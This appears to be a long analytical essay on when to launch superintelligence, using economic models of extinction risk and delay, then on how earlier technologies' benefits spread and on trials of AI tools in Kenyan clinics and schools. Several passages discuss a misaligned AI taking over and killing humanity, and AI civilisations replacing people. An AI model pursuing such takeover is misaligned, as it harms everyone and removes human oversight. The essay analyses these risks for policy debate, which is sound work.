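In another version of the model, the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is and learns from tests. A system with a 20% risk fails each test 20% of the time, so the tests expose very dangerous systems but rarely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, testing shortens the wait by about two years and slightly raises the risk, because good results justify an earlier launch. Testing helps only if whoever controls the launch is willing to act on a bad result.

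### Objections to the surgery model

The constant death rate makes the model greatly overstate the harm of short delays. About 170,000 people die each day, which is 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population, but the model has 2.5% dying each year. The higher figure comes from taking an average of 40 remaining years of life and giving everyone the same yearly chance of death, whatever their age. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, so suppose it is 1% a year over the next decade. Changing only this assumption increases the best wait in the 20% example from eight months to almost nine years.

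The model also gives the full 1,400 years to everyone who survives the launch. If only one person in ten got them and the rest lived as long as they do now, average life expectancy would be 176 years, and the highest acceptable risk in the simple calculation would fall from 97% to 77%. If only one in a hundred got them, it would fall to 25%. Bostrom also concludes that people who are old, ill or poor should want superintelligence sooner than people who are young and comfortable, because they have less to lose and can't wait as long, but this applies to poor patients only if the treatment will reach them. These results give some support to the view that effective altruists neglect the sharing of AI's benefits, because wider access makes a successful launch worth more at every level of risk.

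Average life expectancy can be the same whether everyone shares a gamble or most people are sacrificed for the rest. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give 1,400 years to the other 3%, average life expectancy would be 42 years, slightly better than 40, but hardly anyone would call such a launch an improvement. Bostrom allows for this reading in a footnote, where he says the risk could stand for the expected share of the population that dies. He has replied to critics that the simple calculation shows only what happens to life expectancy and does not establish that a 97% risk is acceptable. The model also leaves out fates worse than death. If a few people used an obedient superintelligence to keep everyone else in servitude, living for 1,400 years would make matters worse.

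Some of the reaction was harsh. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, listed the work under the heading "A Very Bad Paper" in *AI #156 Part 2* and called it highly disappointing. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, described it as a case for accelerationism, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström, who is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65, is one of the existing people whose interests the model is supposed to represent.

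In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic predicted that people would quote its metaphors as a general argument for haste and forget the qualifications. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He thinks it is worth studying on its own because it may be part of a more plausible view, or one faction in a "moral parliament" that gives weight to several theories. This is a fair defence of the exercise, but the critic's prediction was a good one. Exame's *‘Todos morrem mesmo’* (2026), a Brazilian report on the work, said that launching superintelligence could be mathematically justified even if AI destroyed humanity in 96 cases out of 100, though it added that Bostrom doesn't recommend launching immediately.

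### Why longer life matters more than higher income

Most economic arguments for AI are about growth, but growth is a weak reason to risk extinction. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones models a planner who decides how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of killing everyone. Bostrom notes in a survey of earlier models that the planner's choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and that the planner tolerates far more risk if AI also reduces mortality.

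Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year at a 1% yearly risk of extinction, and people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. Another year of AI is worth the risk until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the 10% gain is ten times the 1% risk. That point comes sooner if the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people get richer. Economists measure how quickly it falls with a number called γ.

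If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption is worth as much as the last, and the planner runs the AI for 40 years. By then people are 55 times as rich and have faced a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, and the planner stops after four and a half years, with people 57% richer and a total risk of about 4%. Economists commonly use values between 1 and 3, a range much too wide to settle how long to run the AI.

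With γ at 2, longer life justifies more risk than higher income does. Even infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now, because extra consumption would soon add almost nothing, so people should accept at most a 14% risk of extinction to get it. But if AI doubled everyone's remaining years and left incomes alone, they could accept a risk of up to 50%. That limit falls to 23% if the future is discounted at 3% a year and 40 remaining years become 80. Medicine can add years of life, which are what extinction takes away, while higher income only improves the years people already have.

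Someone who wants AI quickly to cure diseases therefore has a much stronger case than someone who wants it for economic growth. But people might get some of the cures without launching superintelligence. Bostrom concedes that waiting would be far less harmful if effective anti-ageing treatments came from another source, such as more limited AI systems. If people became confident that age-related decline would drop by 90% within five years, he suggests, it might be best to postpone the launch for 50 years. Work on present-day medicine, including the faster clinical trials that Coefficient Giving already supports, thus gives people a reason to be patient about superintelligence. People who treat work on benefits and work on safety as rivals for the same dollar miss this connection.

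Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), starts from the value that governments place on preventing a death, around $10 million in the United States. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than the country's yearly income per head. The argument does not depend on concern for future generations.

The amount people would pay to remove a risk is a poor guide to spending unless the money would remove it. But a research programme that eliminated only a hundredth of the 1% risk would still be worth $1,000 per person, or about $340 billion for the United States alone. Donors expect to give $1.8 billion in 2026, and companies and governments add more, but safety research would have to be extremely ineffective for the current total to look too high.

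### From cornucopia to extinction

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar verdict by comparing whole futures. They study transformative AI, which can do every economically valuable task better than people. They ask how much existential risk a benevolent planner would tolerate in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to avoid the risk. They argue that once machines can completely replace human workers, the economy can grow as fast as people and machines can build computers and robots. They expect growth to approach the 20–30% a year at which computing hardware has historically improved. At 25%, output would double about every three years.

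In the best scenario, called cornucopia, an AI whose goals match human flourishing runs a fully automated economy for people's benefit. In the worst, a misaligned AI takes over and humanity dies out immediately. Extinction can also come later, if a danger builds up unnoticed until a chance event sets it off, or if an AI that has tolerated people learns something or gains an ability that changes its behaviour. A few good years after launch would therefore not prove safety.

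Even the cornucopia outcome begins with AI taking over the important decisions. Growiec and Prettner expect firms that insist on slow human judgement to lose to firms that don't, until people are no longer in charge, and they expect the change to be irreversible. A planner who counts only people's wellbeing can accept this, but someone who thinks people ought to govern themselves may regard the best outcome in the model as a loss, however much people consume.

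Growiec and Prettner find that, with a realistic level of risk aversion, the planner would pay a great deal to reduce even a small chance of extinction. If the risk can't be eliminated, the planner may prefer not to develop transformative AI at all. The main exception is when consumption can improve a year of life without limit. Endless growth can then be good enough to outweigh the danger, just as a planner with γ at 1 accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would pay a remarkable amount for safety.

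They conclude that the world is investing alarmingly little in AI safety. Like Jones's estimate, this conclusion depends on more money buying more safety. They leave out accidents and deliberate misuse, so their estimate of what safety is worth is probably too low. They also treat the choice as a trade-off between existential risk and growth. Bostrom's gamble looks so much better largely because success would bring more than a thousand extra years of life.

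### Whose future counts

The same numbers imply a much longer wait if the aim is to protect humanity's long-run future. In Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), the drawback of waiting is the chance that some other disaster ends civilisation first. People who die of old age in the meantime don't count as a reason to hurry, because others replace them. Suppose that nuclear war, engineered pandemics and other dangers together carry a 0.1% yearly chance of an existential catastrophe. With a 20% AI risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 29 years, compared with eight months in the surgery model. By then, the AI risk is below 1%.

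If the other dangers were three times as great, humanity should launch at a risk of just under 3%. Binder was surprised by how easily risks of a few percent could be rational for humanity as a whole. He also warned that people who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to accept more risk, so better safety techniques might lead them to launch earlier instead of more safely.

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of Mechanize, which aims to automate work, thinks effective altruists are less impartial about AI takeover than they believe. Like MacAskill, he expects an AI that replaced humanity to build a civilisation of its own. He argues that a strict utilitarian who calls takeover a catastrophe therefore needs a reason to think that AIs would be unconscious or have worse aims than humans. Barnett says effective altruists rarely give such a reason, and that many of them hold theories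 of mind on which AIs probably would be conscious. He suspects that the usual case for delay relies on a preference for the human species itself.

He thinks human extinction would be terrible for everyone alive when it happened. But he thinks concern for living people also counts against delay, because they would miss the cures. He considers acceleration the more sensible choice for them if the risk of extinction is below about 15%, and delay reasonable if it is above about 50%.

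Critics objected that Barnett was assuming an AI civilisation would be as valuable as a human one, which is a very strong claim. He answered that without evidence it could just as well be better as worse, so people should suspend judgement. But a utilitarian loses so little from delay in the long run that it would be justified even if an AI civilisation were only slightly less valuable. Suppose a year's delay cuts the risk of takeover by one percentage point, and an AI civilisation would be 99% as good as ours. The delay preserves 0.01 × 0.01, or a ten-thousandth, of the future's value. If civilisation could last a billion years, losing one of them loses a billionth of that value. The gain is 100,000 times the loss, so Barnett's argument against delay works only if an AI civilisation's expected value is higher than ours or almost exactly equal to it.

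Uncertainty about whether a human or an AI civilisation would be better also gives an impartial person a reason to wait. People who survive can study the question and create AI successors later if that turns out to be best, whereas an AI civilisation that had killed everyone might not want to bring them back. MacAskill's pessimism about how close humans would come to the best future does help Barnett's case a little, since it sets a fairly low standard for an AI civilisation to meet. It is hard to see how either side could show which civilisation would do better before building one of them.

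In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026), who directs the Center for AI Safety, warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. He fears that these utilitarians don't favour humans enough, whereas Barnett complains that effective altruists favour humans too much to be good utilitarians. Both are pointing to the same feature of utilitarianism. If happy AIs count as much as happy people, and there could be vastly more of them, the survival of eight billion humans is a small part of total welfare.

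The theory can't show how many people at AI companies would take that risk, because that depends on their motives. Some seem to expect AI to take charge. *Being Against Handoverism*, another of Mowshowitz's articles, quotes an Axios report that executives at rival AI companies object to the view, which they call common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent systems. This is weak evidence for Hendrycks's more serious charge, because rivals are an unreliable source on what Anthropic's staff think, and someone who wants AIs to make many decisions may believe people would be better off that way.

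### The slowdown Amodei asked for

In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate the speed of its progress, and that governments cooperate across borders. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two". More than 1,300 employees of American AI companies had already signed an open letter asking the government to support work on ways to "pace" automated AI research. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, take that to mean slowing progress towards AI systems that do all the research needed to improve themselves. They warn that a slowdown could delay new cures and abundant robotic labour, and they want governments to prepare now for a possible slowdown and decide later whether to impose one.

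Suppose, as before, that launching today would carry a 20% risk of killing everyone. The table gives the expected share of people now alive who would still be alive after the launch, taking into account the chance that it fails. The middle column uses the death rate in Bostrom's model, 2.5% a year, and the last uses the world's current rate of about 0.8%.

| Share of the risk that safety work removes each year | Launch now | Launch in two years, 2.5% die each year | Launch in two years, 0.8% die each year |
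|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 76.1% | 78.7% |
| 10% | 80% | 79.7% | 82.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 90.4% | 93.5% |

At the world's current death rate, a two-year delay saves lives if safety work removes more than about 3% of the remaining risk each year. That is a modest requirement, even for someone who cares only about people now alive. Safety work must achieve much more if the initial risk is low. If the risk today is 2%, ordinary deaths over two years would nearly equal the expected deaths from launching AI now, and safety work would have to remove over half of the remaining risk each year to make up for them. If the initial risk is high, much slower progress is enough to justify delay. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano puts the chance of disaster at 50% if companies press ahead as fast as they can. If disaster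 means that everyone dies and safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, a two-year delay raises the expected share of people who survive from 50% to about 59%.

To judge Amodei's proposal in Bostrom's terms, we would need to know how much the extra time would improve safety, and whether that time would come before or after AGI exists. In Bostrom's model with a late burst of safety progress, the best policy can be to speed up now and pause later, which is close to the opposite of pacing. But this advice matters most if AGI is still many years away. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz sees a substantial chance that companies will develop superintelligence in 2027. If they do, a slowdown that begins now would cover the period in which Bostrom expects safety work to be most productive.

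In Jones's model, the value of the slowdown depends on how much yearly risk it avoids, how much growth it postpones and, above all, whether it delays medicine that extends life. In Growiec and Prettner's model, it depends on how the losses from delay compare with those from other ways to reduce the same risk. For a utilitarian persuaded by Barnett, it depends on whether the extra time makes it more likely that those who come after us, human or machine, will live well. Nobody has good estimates for most of these factors, although evaluators who work inside the companies might provide some evidence on how fast safety is improving.

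None of the models includes the politics of slowing down, which could matter more than any of their inputs. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause could backfire. For example, work might move to military programmes or less scrupulous countries, or chips might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when it ends. He is most comfortable with a pause in which a leading company uses its lead to take extra precautions, because it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks such leads amount to a few months at most. A slowdown of a year or two would therefore require several companies, and probably several governments, to act together, which brings back many of the dangers on his list. A temporary agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs, with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres are idle, might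 avoid some of these dangers.

### Which conclusions survive

The exact launch dates and the 97% figure both depend heavily on the assumptions behind them. In the 20% example, the best wait ranges from eight months to 29 years, depending on the death rate and on whose future counts.

The value of safety work that delays nothing is much more robust. Such work saves lives in Bostrom's model, lets Jones's planner run the AI for longer, and is worth a great deal to Growiec and Prettner's planner even under the assumptions most favourable to growth. Someone could regard it as a waste only if they expected AIs to use the future better than people would and gave little weight to the people the AIs killed. This supports effective altruists' spending on alignment, though it doesn't show that the next dollar should go there.

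A short delay is easy to defend if the risk is as high as many AI safety researchers believe and the extra time allows them to reduce it even modestly. A ban lasting generations is harder to defend to people now alive, because nearly all of them would die before it ended. Supporting such a ban requires believing that the risk is extreme and that safety research can reduce it only slowly, or being willing to put future people first. Effective altruists who call for a very long pause should be open about what they are asking of people now alive, and the critics are right that many of them have treated that sacrifice as negligible.

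These models still take for granted most of the outcomes that the critics want effective altruists to work towards. In them, a successful launch automatically brings long lives and abundance to everyone. If success would bring much less, or benefit only a few, people have less reason to hurry and more reason to use a delay for other work as well as alignment research.

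## How the benefits of earlier technologies spread

Earlier technologies spread slowly and unevenly, but in the long run they made most people much better off. According to *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a World Intellectual Property Organization working paper by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, world income per person has risen more than tenfold since the Industrial Revolution began, and life expectancy in rich countries has risen from about 40 years to over 80. Most of the people who built the mills and power stations wanted to make money rather than to do good. If AI's benefits spread in the same way, altruists may have little to add. Whether they do depends on how long people had to wait for the earlier benefits, who got them first, and what ended the wait.

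### Wages in industrial Britain

Between 1780 and 1840, output per British worker rose by 46%, but real wages (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%. In *Engels' pause*, Allen (2009) names this period after Friedrich Engels, who described the condition of English workers in 1845. Real wages did not grow at all from 1800 to 1830, as the famous inventions spread through the economy, so a man who started work at 15 in 1800 was 45 before average wages began to rise. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Over the 120 years, output per worker grew about 2.8-fold and real wages 2.5-fold, so workers eventually received most of the gain.

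Allen explains the pause and the recovery by a shortage of capital. The new technology required factories, machines, and houses for workers who moved to the towns, and Britain had too few of them. The return on capital therefore rose from about 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20% in the middle of the nineteenth, and capitalists' share of national income rose from 20% to over 40%. Workers saved almost nothing, but capitalists saved about a fifth of their profits, so higher profits paid for more investment. By mid-century Britain had built enough capital to match its technology, and wages began to rise along with output.

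This explanation depends on how easily employers could use capital in place of workers. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which Allen puts at about 0.2 for Britain in 1810. At that value, a 10% rise in wages relative to the cost of capital would lead firms to use only about 2% more capital per worker. A new mill was of little use without people to work in it, so investment eventually made workers scarce and raised their pay. Population growth pushed pay down by adding workers. When Allen reran his model with a constant population, the pause almost disappeared.

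Gregory Clark, another economic historian, thinks workers did much better than this. He uses a different price index, which shows wages rising faster, and he thinks output grew more slowly. Allen replies that even Clark's wage figures show a pause, though a milder one. Other historians blame the pause on the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen's model reproduces the timing of the recovery without either of them. He fitted the model to the division of income in 1770 and 1860 but not in between, so this is fairly good evidence for his mechanism, though it doesn't show that wars and tariffs had no effect.

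Allen's model gives some support to leaving AI's benefits to markets, because wages in it recover without trade unions, votes for workers or a welfare state. He thinks wages could not have kept pace with output from the start, because owners needed the extra profits to pay for investment. Taxing those profits to raise wages might have prolonged the pause in wage growth, unless the government invested some of the money. But leaving it to the market meant that two generations of workers got very little from the most productive economy in the world.

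### Electricity in American factories

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882. David (1990), in *The Dynamo and the Computer*, found that by 1899 only 3% of American homes had electric light, and that electric motors provided less than 5% of the power driving factory machinery. According to horsepower figures that Atack and Bateman compiled in *Power in manufacturing*, the motors' share was 55% in 1919 and 82% in 1929.

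Even the factories that bought motors gained little at first, because they used them like steam engines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the older system, in which one engine turned iron shafts running the length of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. Early adopters replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

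The large gains came when manufacturers adopted unit drive, giving each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to be lined up under a shaft, so manufacturers could arrange them in the order of the work. They could also build lighter, single-storey factories and repair one section while the rest kept running. David and Wright (1999) report in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* that American manufacturing output had for about three decades grown less than 1% a year faster than its inputs of labour and capital. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew more than 5% a year faster, and productivity growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups.

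David and Wright give several reasons for the delay. The old factories still worked, and it didn't pay to scrap them. Electricity from large regional power stations became much cheaper only after about 1914, partly because utilities had moved from municipal to state regulation, making it easier to build networks across many towns. Labour also became expensive. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage in industry, relative to prices, was 50 to 70% higher than a decade earlier. Employers became more selective about whom they hired, and workers changed jobs less often.

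None of this required a philanthropist, and one would probably have struggled to persuade mill owners to abandon factories that still made money. But governments influenced the timing through their decisions about utilities and immigration, whether or not they were considering factory productivity. Someone who wants AI's benefits sooner might achieve more by changing a few such rules than by paying for the technology, which companies will buy anyway once it is profitable.

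### How long technologies take to reach other countries

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 major technologies in 166 countries and found that, on average, countries adopted them 45 years after their invention. Records of a technology's first use in a country are often missing, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how its use grew afterwards. Use grows fastest just after a technology arrives and then more steadily, so a country where that growth is still slowing sharply probably adopted the technology recently. They also estimate that differences in adoption account for at least a quarter of the differences in income per head between countries.

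Adoption lags have shortened. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft of the same paper notes that adoption sped up throughout the past two centuries, so the trend began long before computers. The most recent estimates, by Fink and colleagues, cover 31 technologies and 139 countries. The average lag is 41 years, but it varies greatly.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Average intensity of use (advanced economies = 100%) |
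|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 | 86% |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 | 28% |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 | 46% |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 | 24% |
| Mobile phones | 1973 | 14 | 43% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 44% |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 | 135% |

Part of this improvement comes from how the lags are calculated. A network invented in 2009 can't yet have a lag of 50 years, and countries that still lack it don't count towards the average. The abstract also gives a lag of 15 years for technologies invented after 2000, although the estimates in the paper are 7 years for 3G and 2 for 4G. The figure for mobile phones is more convincing, because long lags have had half a century to appear and almost no country in the sample took more than 19 years. But not every recent technology has spread quickly. The average lag for solar power, counted from the first silicon cell in 1954, is 56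 years.

Poor countries now get new technologies sooner, but they still use most of them much less. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, found that over two centuries the gap between when Western and other countries adopted technologies had narrowed, while the gap in how intensively they used each one had widened. The gap in use remains after accounting for richer countries buying more of everything. Average income in Western countries rose from 1.9 times the average elsewhere in 1820 to 7.2 times in 2000, and Comin and Mestieri attribute about three-quarters of that increase to these patterns of adoption and use. They don't try to explain why use diverged, so donors can't learn from their work what to fix.

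Fink and colleagues see signs that the gap in use is closing for digital technologies, and report that developing countries use 4G more intensively than rich ones. But their data for mobile networks count everyone within range of a signal, whether or not they can afford a phone. For the internet, where the data come closer to actual use, developing countries still average only 44% of the level in advanced economies.

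These studies may also make the spread of technology look more reliable than it is. Fink and colleagues, like Comin and Mestieri before them, chose major technologies that both rich and poor countries had widely adopted, so an invention that never reached the poor would not be in the data. The studies also cover little medicine. The only medical technologies in the newer one are kidney transplants, liver transplants and heart surgery, with usable estimates for at most 24 countries each.

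### HIV drugs

Combinations of antiretroviral drugs made HIV a treatable disease in 1996, and within a few years deaths from AIDS fell steeply in rich countries. But most people with the virus lived in poor countries, where hardly anyone could pay the $10,000 or more that a year's treatment cost. At the end of 2003, only about 400,000 people in low- and middle-income countries were taking the drugs, while AIDS was killing roughly two million people a year. By 2012, nearly ten million people in those countries were taking them.

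For HIV treatment to spread, its price had to fall and someone other than the patients had to pay. In 2001 Cipla, an Indian manufacturer of generic drugs, offered a year's treatment for about $350. Activists in South Africa and elsewhere pressed governments and drug companies to allow generic copies. Donor governments set up the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria in 2002, and the United States announced PEPFAR, its HIV programme, in 2003. Treating ten million people would cost $3.5 billion a year at $350 each, but $100 billion at the earlier price of $10,000, more than any donor was likely to provide.

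Markets played a part, since drug companies developed the medicines in the hope of profit, and competition from Cipla, another profit-making company, cut the price. But Cipla could make copies because Indian law did not then allow patents on medicines themselves, and it found so many customers because donors paid. Cheap copies would have come eventually, since patents expire after about 20 years, but the campaign brought them forward by years in which millions of people would otherwise have died. Of the cases considered here, this is the clearest support for the complaint that effective altruists neglect how AI's benefits will be shared, since a cure that AI discovers could be just as slow to reach people who can't pay for it.

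### Nuclear power

Technology optimists can cite nuclear power as a benefit the world lost through excessive caution. Around 1970, many engineers expected reactors to supply most of the world's electricity. Orders then dwindled in most Western countries, and the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 strengthened public opposition. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactors and kept burning coal, which pollutes the air.

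A rough calculation suggests that fear of nuclear power could have caused far more American deaths than nuclear power did. If coal power causes 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, nuclear power causes almost none, and a large reactor generates eight terawatt-hours a year, then a hundred more reactors in place of coal would have prevented 20,000 deaths a year, or 800,000 over 40 years.

That conclusion holds only if caution was the reason utilities did not build the reactors, and it was probably only one of several. American orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island, because demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the oil shock of 1973, interest rates were high and construction costs were rising. Stricter safety rules caused some of the rise in costs, but so did poor management and a lack of standard designs. Utilities would not have needed some of the cancelled plants,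 and others would have replaced gas, which is cleaner than coal. Coal plants also became less deadly as utilities fitted better filters. The true toll could easily be a small fraction of 800,000 deaths, though still large.

France's government launched a large reactor programme in 1974, and by the 1990s a state-owned utility was getting about three-quarters of the country's electricity from nuclear power. So anyone who cites nuclear power as a reason for less caution also has a reason for more planning. The example also supports some of the safety work that optimists dislike, because a serious accident can deprive the public of a technology's benefits for decades. Someone who wanted cheap nuclear power in 1978 could have helped a good deal by preventing the accident at Three Mile Island. For people who want to slow AI, the example is a warning that a temporary halt can become permanent. Once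 a country stops building reactors, its engineers retire and its suppliers close, so starting again becomes slower and more expensive.

### Two readings of the record

This history gives considerable support to effective altruists who prefer to let companies deliver the benefits of AI. Firms adopted steam and electricity because doing so was profitable, British wages recovered, and technologies now spread between countries much faster than they once did. The record suggests that the world will probably become richer eventually, with little help from philanthropists.

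Planning helped spread the benefits of earlier technologies, even if altruists did little of it. Much of the gain in life expectancy came from clean water, sewers and vaccination, which governments paid for or required. Utility regulators helped to bring cheap power to American factories, and donors and activists brought HIV drugs to Africa. Such efforts mostly affected when a technology arrived and who could use it, and were rarely necessary for it to be useful at all.

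How much a delay in spreading benefits matters depends on which benefits someone has in mind. A longtermist who follows Bostrom's arithmetic will regard a delay of 20 years as trivial, so she will see this history as a reason to concentrate on preventing catastrophe. But people alive today may die without a treatment that reaches them 20 years late. The history is therefore a strong reason to work on sharing AI's benefits, but only a weak one to work on increasing their total. It is very little help in judging whether the distant future will be close to the best possible one, because moral progress is more relevant to that question than the spread of telephones.

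### If machines can replace most workers

In all these cases, employers still needed people, and ordinary people came to share in the gains largely through wages. This is the main reason to doubt that history is a good guide to AI. British wages rose once investment had made workers scarce, and American industrial wages rose when immigration stopped. Strikes and votes helped too, but in Britain they may have mattered less at first. Parliament gave the vote to many urban working men only in 1867 and secured the legal position of trade unions in 1871, decades after wages had begun to rise. Workers' political strength, including their power to strike, also depended partly on their economic value.

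AI that could do almost any job would remove that scarcity. In Allen's Britain, more capital meant more demand for workers, because each new mill had to hire people. A new data centre that supplies the equivalent of more workers would instead give people more competition for jobs. Suppose an AI system can do someone's job as well as she can for $20,000 a year. An employer who cares only about cost won't pay her more than that. If the cost of the system halves every two years, that limit falls to $625 a year after ten years. Many goods would be cheaper by then, but land and housing might not be.

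This applies only if AI can do nearly everything. While some necessary tasks still require people, automating the rest can make those tasks more valuable and raise the pay of anyone who can do them. An economy at that stage might behave much like Britain's after 1840. Nobody knows how long the stage would last, though some people may always prefer a human nurse or teacher.

In Allen's account, British workers owned almost nothing, so they received none of the extra profits and had to wait for their labour to become more valuable before they benefited. If AI makes most labour less valuable, people without property might never benefit unless they acquire a share in the machines or a government taxes the owners on their behalf.

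## Trials and measurements of AI in use

Clinics, schools and companies already use AI, so researchers can check whether capable systems produce the benefits people expect. The strongest evidence comes from randomised trials, which use chance to decide who gets an AI tool, so the people with and without it should otherwise be similar. AI often improves the task it helps with, such as writing clinical notes or code. Patients, pupils and customers usually gain less, and sometimes they don't gain at all.

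### A clinical assistant in Nairobi

Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors for every 1,000 people, compared with 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. In Kenya, clinical officers with a three-year diploma often provide primary care instead. Penda Health, a social enterprise with clinics in and around Nairobi, has given some of its clinical officers an assistant called AI Consult. As an officer types notes into a patient's electronic record, an OpenAI language model checks them and flags possible mistakes.

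The first large study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics. Physicians who reviewed records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors when clinical officers had an AI assistant. But fewer errors in the records don't necessarily mean healthier patients, and Penda and OpenAI, both partners in the study, had an interest in a good result.

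In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and followed 9,691 patients for 14 days. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other, but at some clinics one group of officers saw far more of the patients than the other. After adjusting for clinic and clinician, the researchers estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial doesn't show that AI helped patients. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

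The officers' notes did improve. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that experts would approve of the recorded diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with AI. The improvement may have done little for patients because officers often disregarded good advice. Experts examined 1,000 cases in which AI Consult issued its most serious kind of warning, and rated 92% of its advice as safe and appropriate. Officers followed it fully in only 20% of cases and ignored it in 23%, and the experts thought the officers' decisions unjustified in 72%.

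Patients also faced obstacles after diagnosis. Among those whom officers using AI identified as at risk of diabetes, only 5% had a test, compared with 6% without AI. Among those newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, only 17% began treatment with AI in use, compared with 24% without it. A language model can prompt an officer to order a test, but the patient may be unable to pay for it.

The trial may also have missed some benefits. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, so the assistant had less to correct than it might have in a rural public clinic, and 14 days is too short to see the effect of treating high blood pressure. Michigan Public (2026) reports that a clinical officer named Njeri referred a baby with an unusual heart sound to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. Njeri credits AI Consult and says that on any other day she would have sent the child home. A diagnosis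 like this could save a life without visibly changing the failure rate among several thousand patients.

The model cost about four cents a patient. If the central estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is right, preventing one failure costs about $8 in model fees, which would probably be a bargain even with computers and training included. If the true effect is zero, the remaining benefits are better notes and perhaps slightly cheaper prescriptions. Spending on antibiotics was about 15 cents a patient lower with AI, though the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

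### Tutors that pupils don't use

De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues (2025), in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, tested AI tutoring in nine public secondary schools in Benin City, Nigeria. Pupils could attend twelve 90-minute sessions after school over six weeks. They worked in pairs at a shared computer, practising English with Microsoft's Copilot chatbot, while a teacher kept them on task. In a final test they scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than the control group, enough to move an average pupil ahead of about 62% of the others. The test also covered digital skills and knowledge of AI, which sessions with a chatbot would improve. The gain was 0.24 in the English part of the test and 0.21 in the schools' end-of-term English exam.

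These effects are large for a short programme, but AI may not explain all of them. The control group had no after-school sessions, so the pupils with AI also had up to 18 more hours of supervised study. Only 64% of the pupils offered tutoring took the final test, and only 50% of the control group did. The effect remained positive when De Simone and colleagues made cautious assumptions about the missing pupils, but without the largest school it fell to 0.16 and was only weakly significant. They also predict gains of 1.2 to 2.2 standard deviations from a full year of sessions, which assumes that pupils would keep improving at the same rate all year.

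A longer trial in the United States found a much smaller effect. Oreopoulos and Low (2026), in *One Click Away*, studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee for two years. Randomly assigned pupils used Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises, during their daily remedial maths sessions. They also had an AI tutor, Khanmigo, that coached them instead of giving answers. Their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, about what Khan Academy achieves without AI. Because pupils received the exercises and the tutor together, the trial can't isolate what the tutor added.

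Almost all the pupils tried Khanmigo, but few used it seriously. The median pupil sent it a message in only 17% of the sessions in which she made a mistake, and most messages were bare answers or clicks on suggested prompts. In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, emphasises the trial's estimated gain of 0.14 from a full year of active participation. That figure suggests what the programme could do for pupils who take part, but a school that buys it can't assume that its pupils will. Chalkbeat, an education news site, notes that Khan had called the tutor a "non-event" for most students.

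Adding people doesn't always solve this. Robinson, Gormley and colleagues (2026), in *Access is Not Enough*, ran two trials with 355 younger American pupils who all had an AI reading tutor. Some also had a human helper, either a member of staff or an older pupil, who encouraged them but did not teach. Pupils without a helper averaged two minutes a week in one district and five in the other, although the supplier recommended at least 30. Helpers added one minute in the first district and four in the second, and reading scores did not improve. Since every pupil had the AI, these trials show how hard it is to get children to use a tutor, but can't measure how well it teaches those who do.

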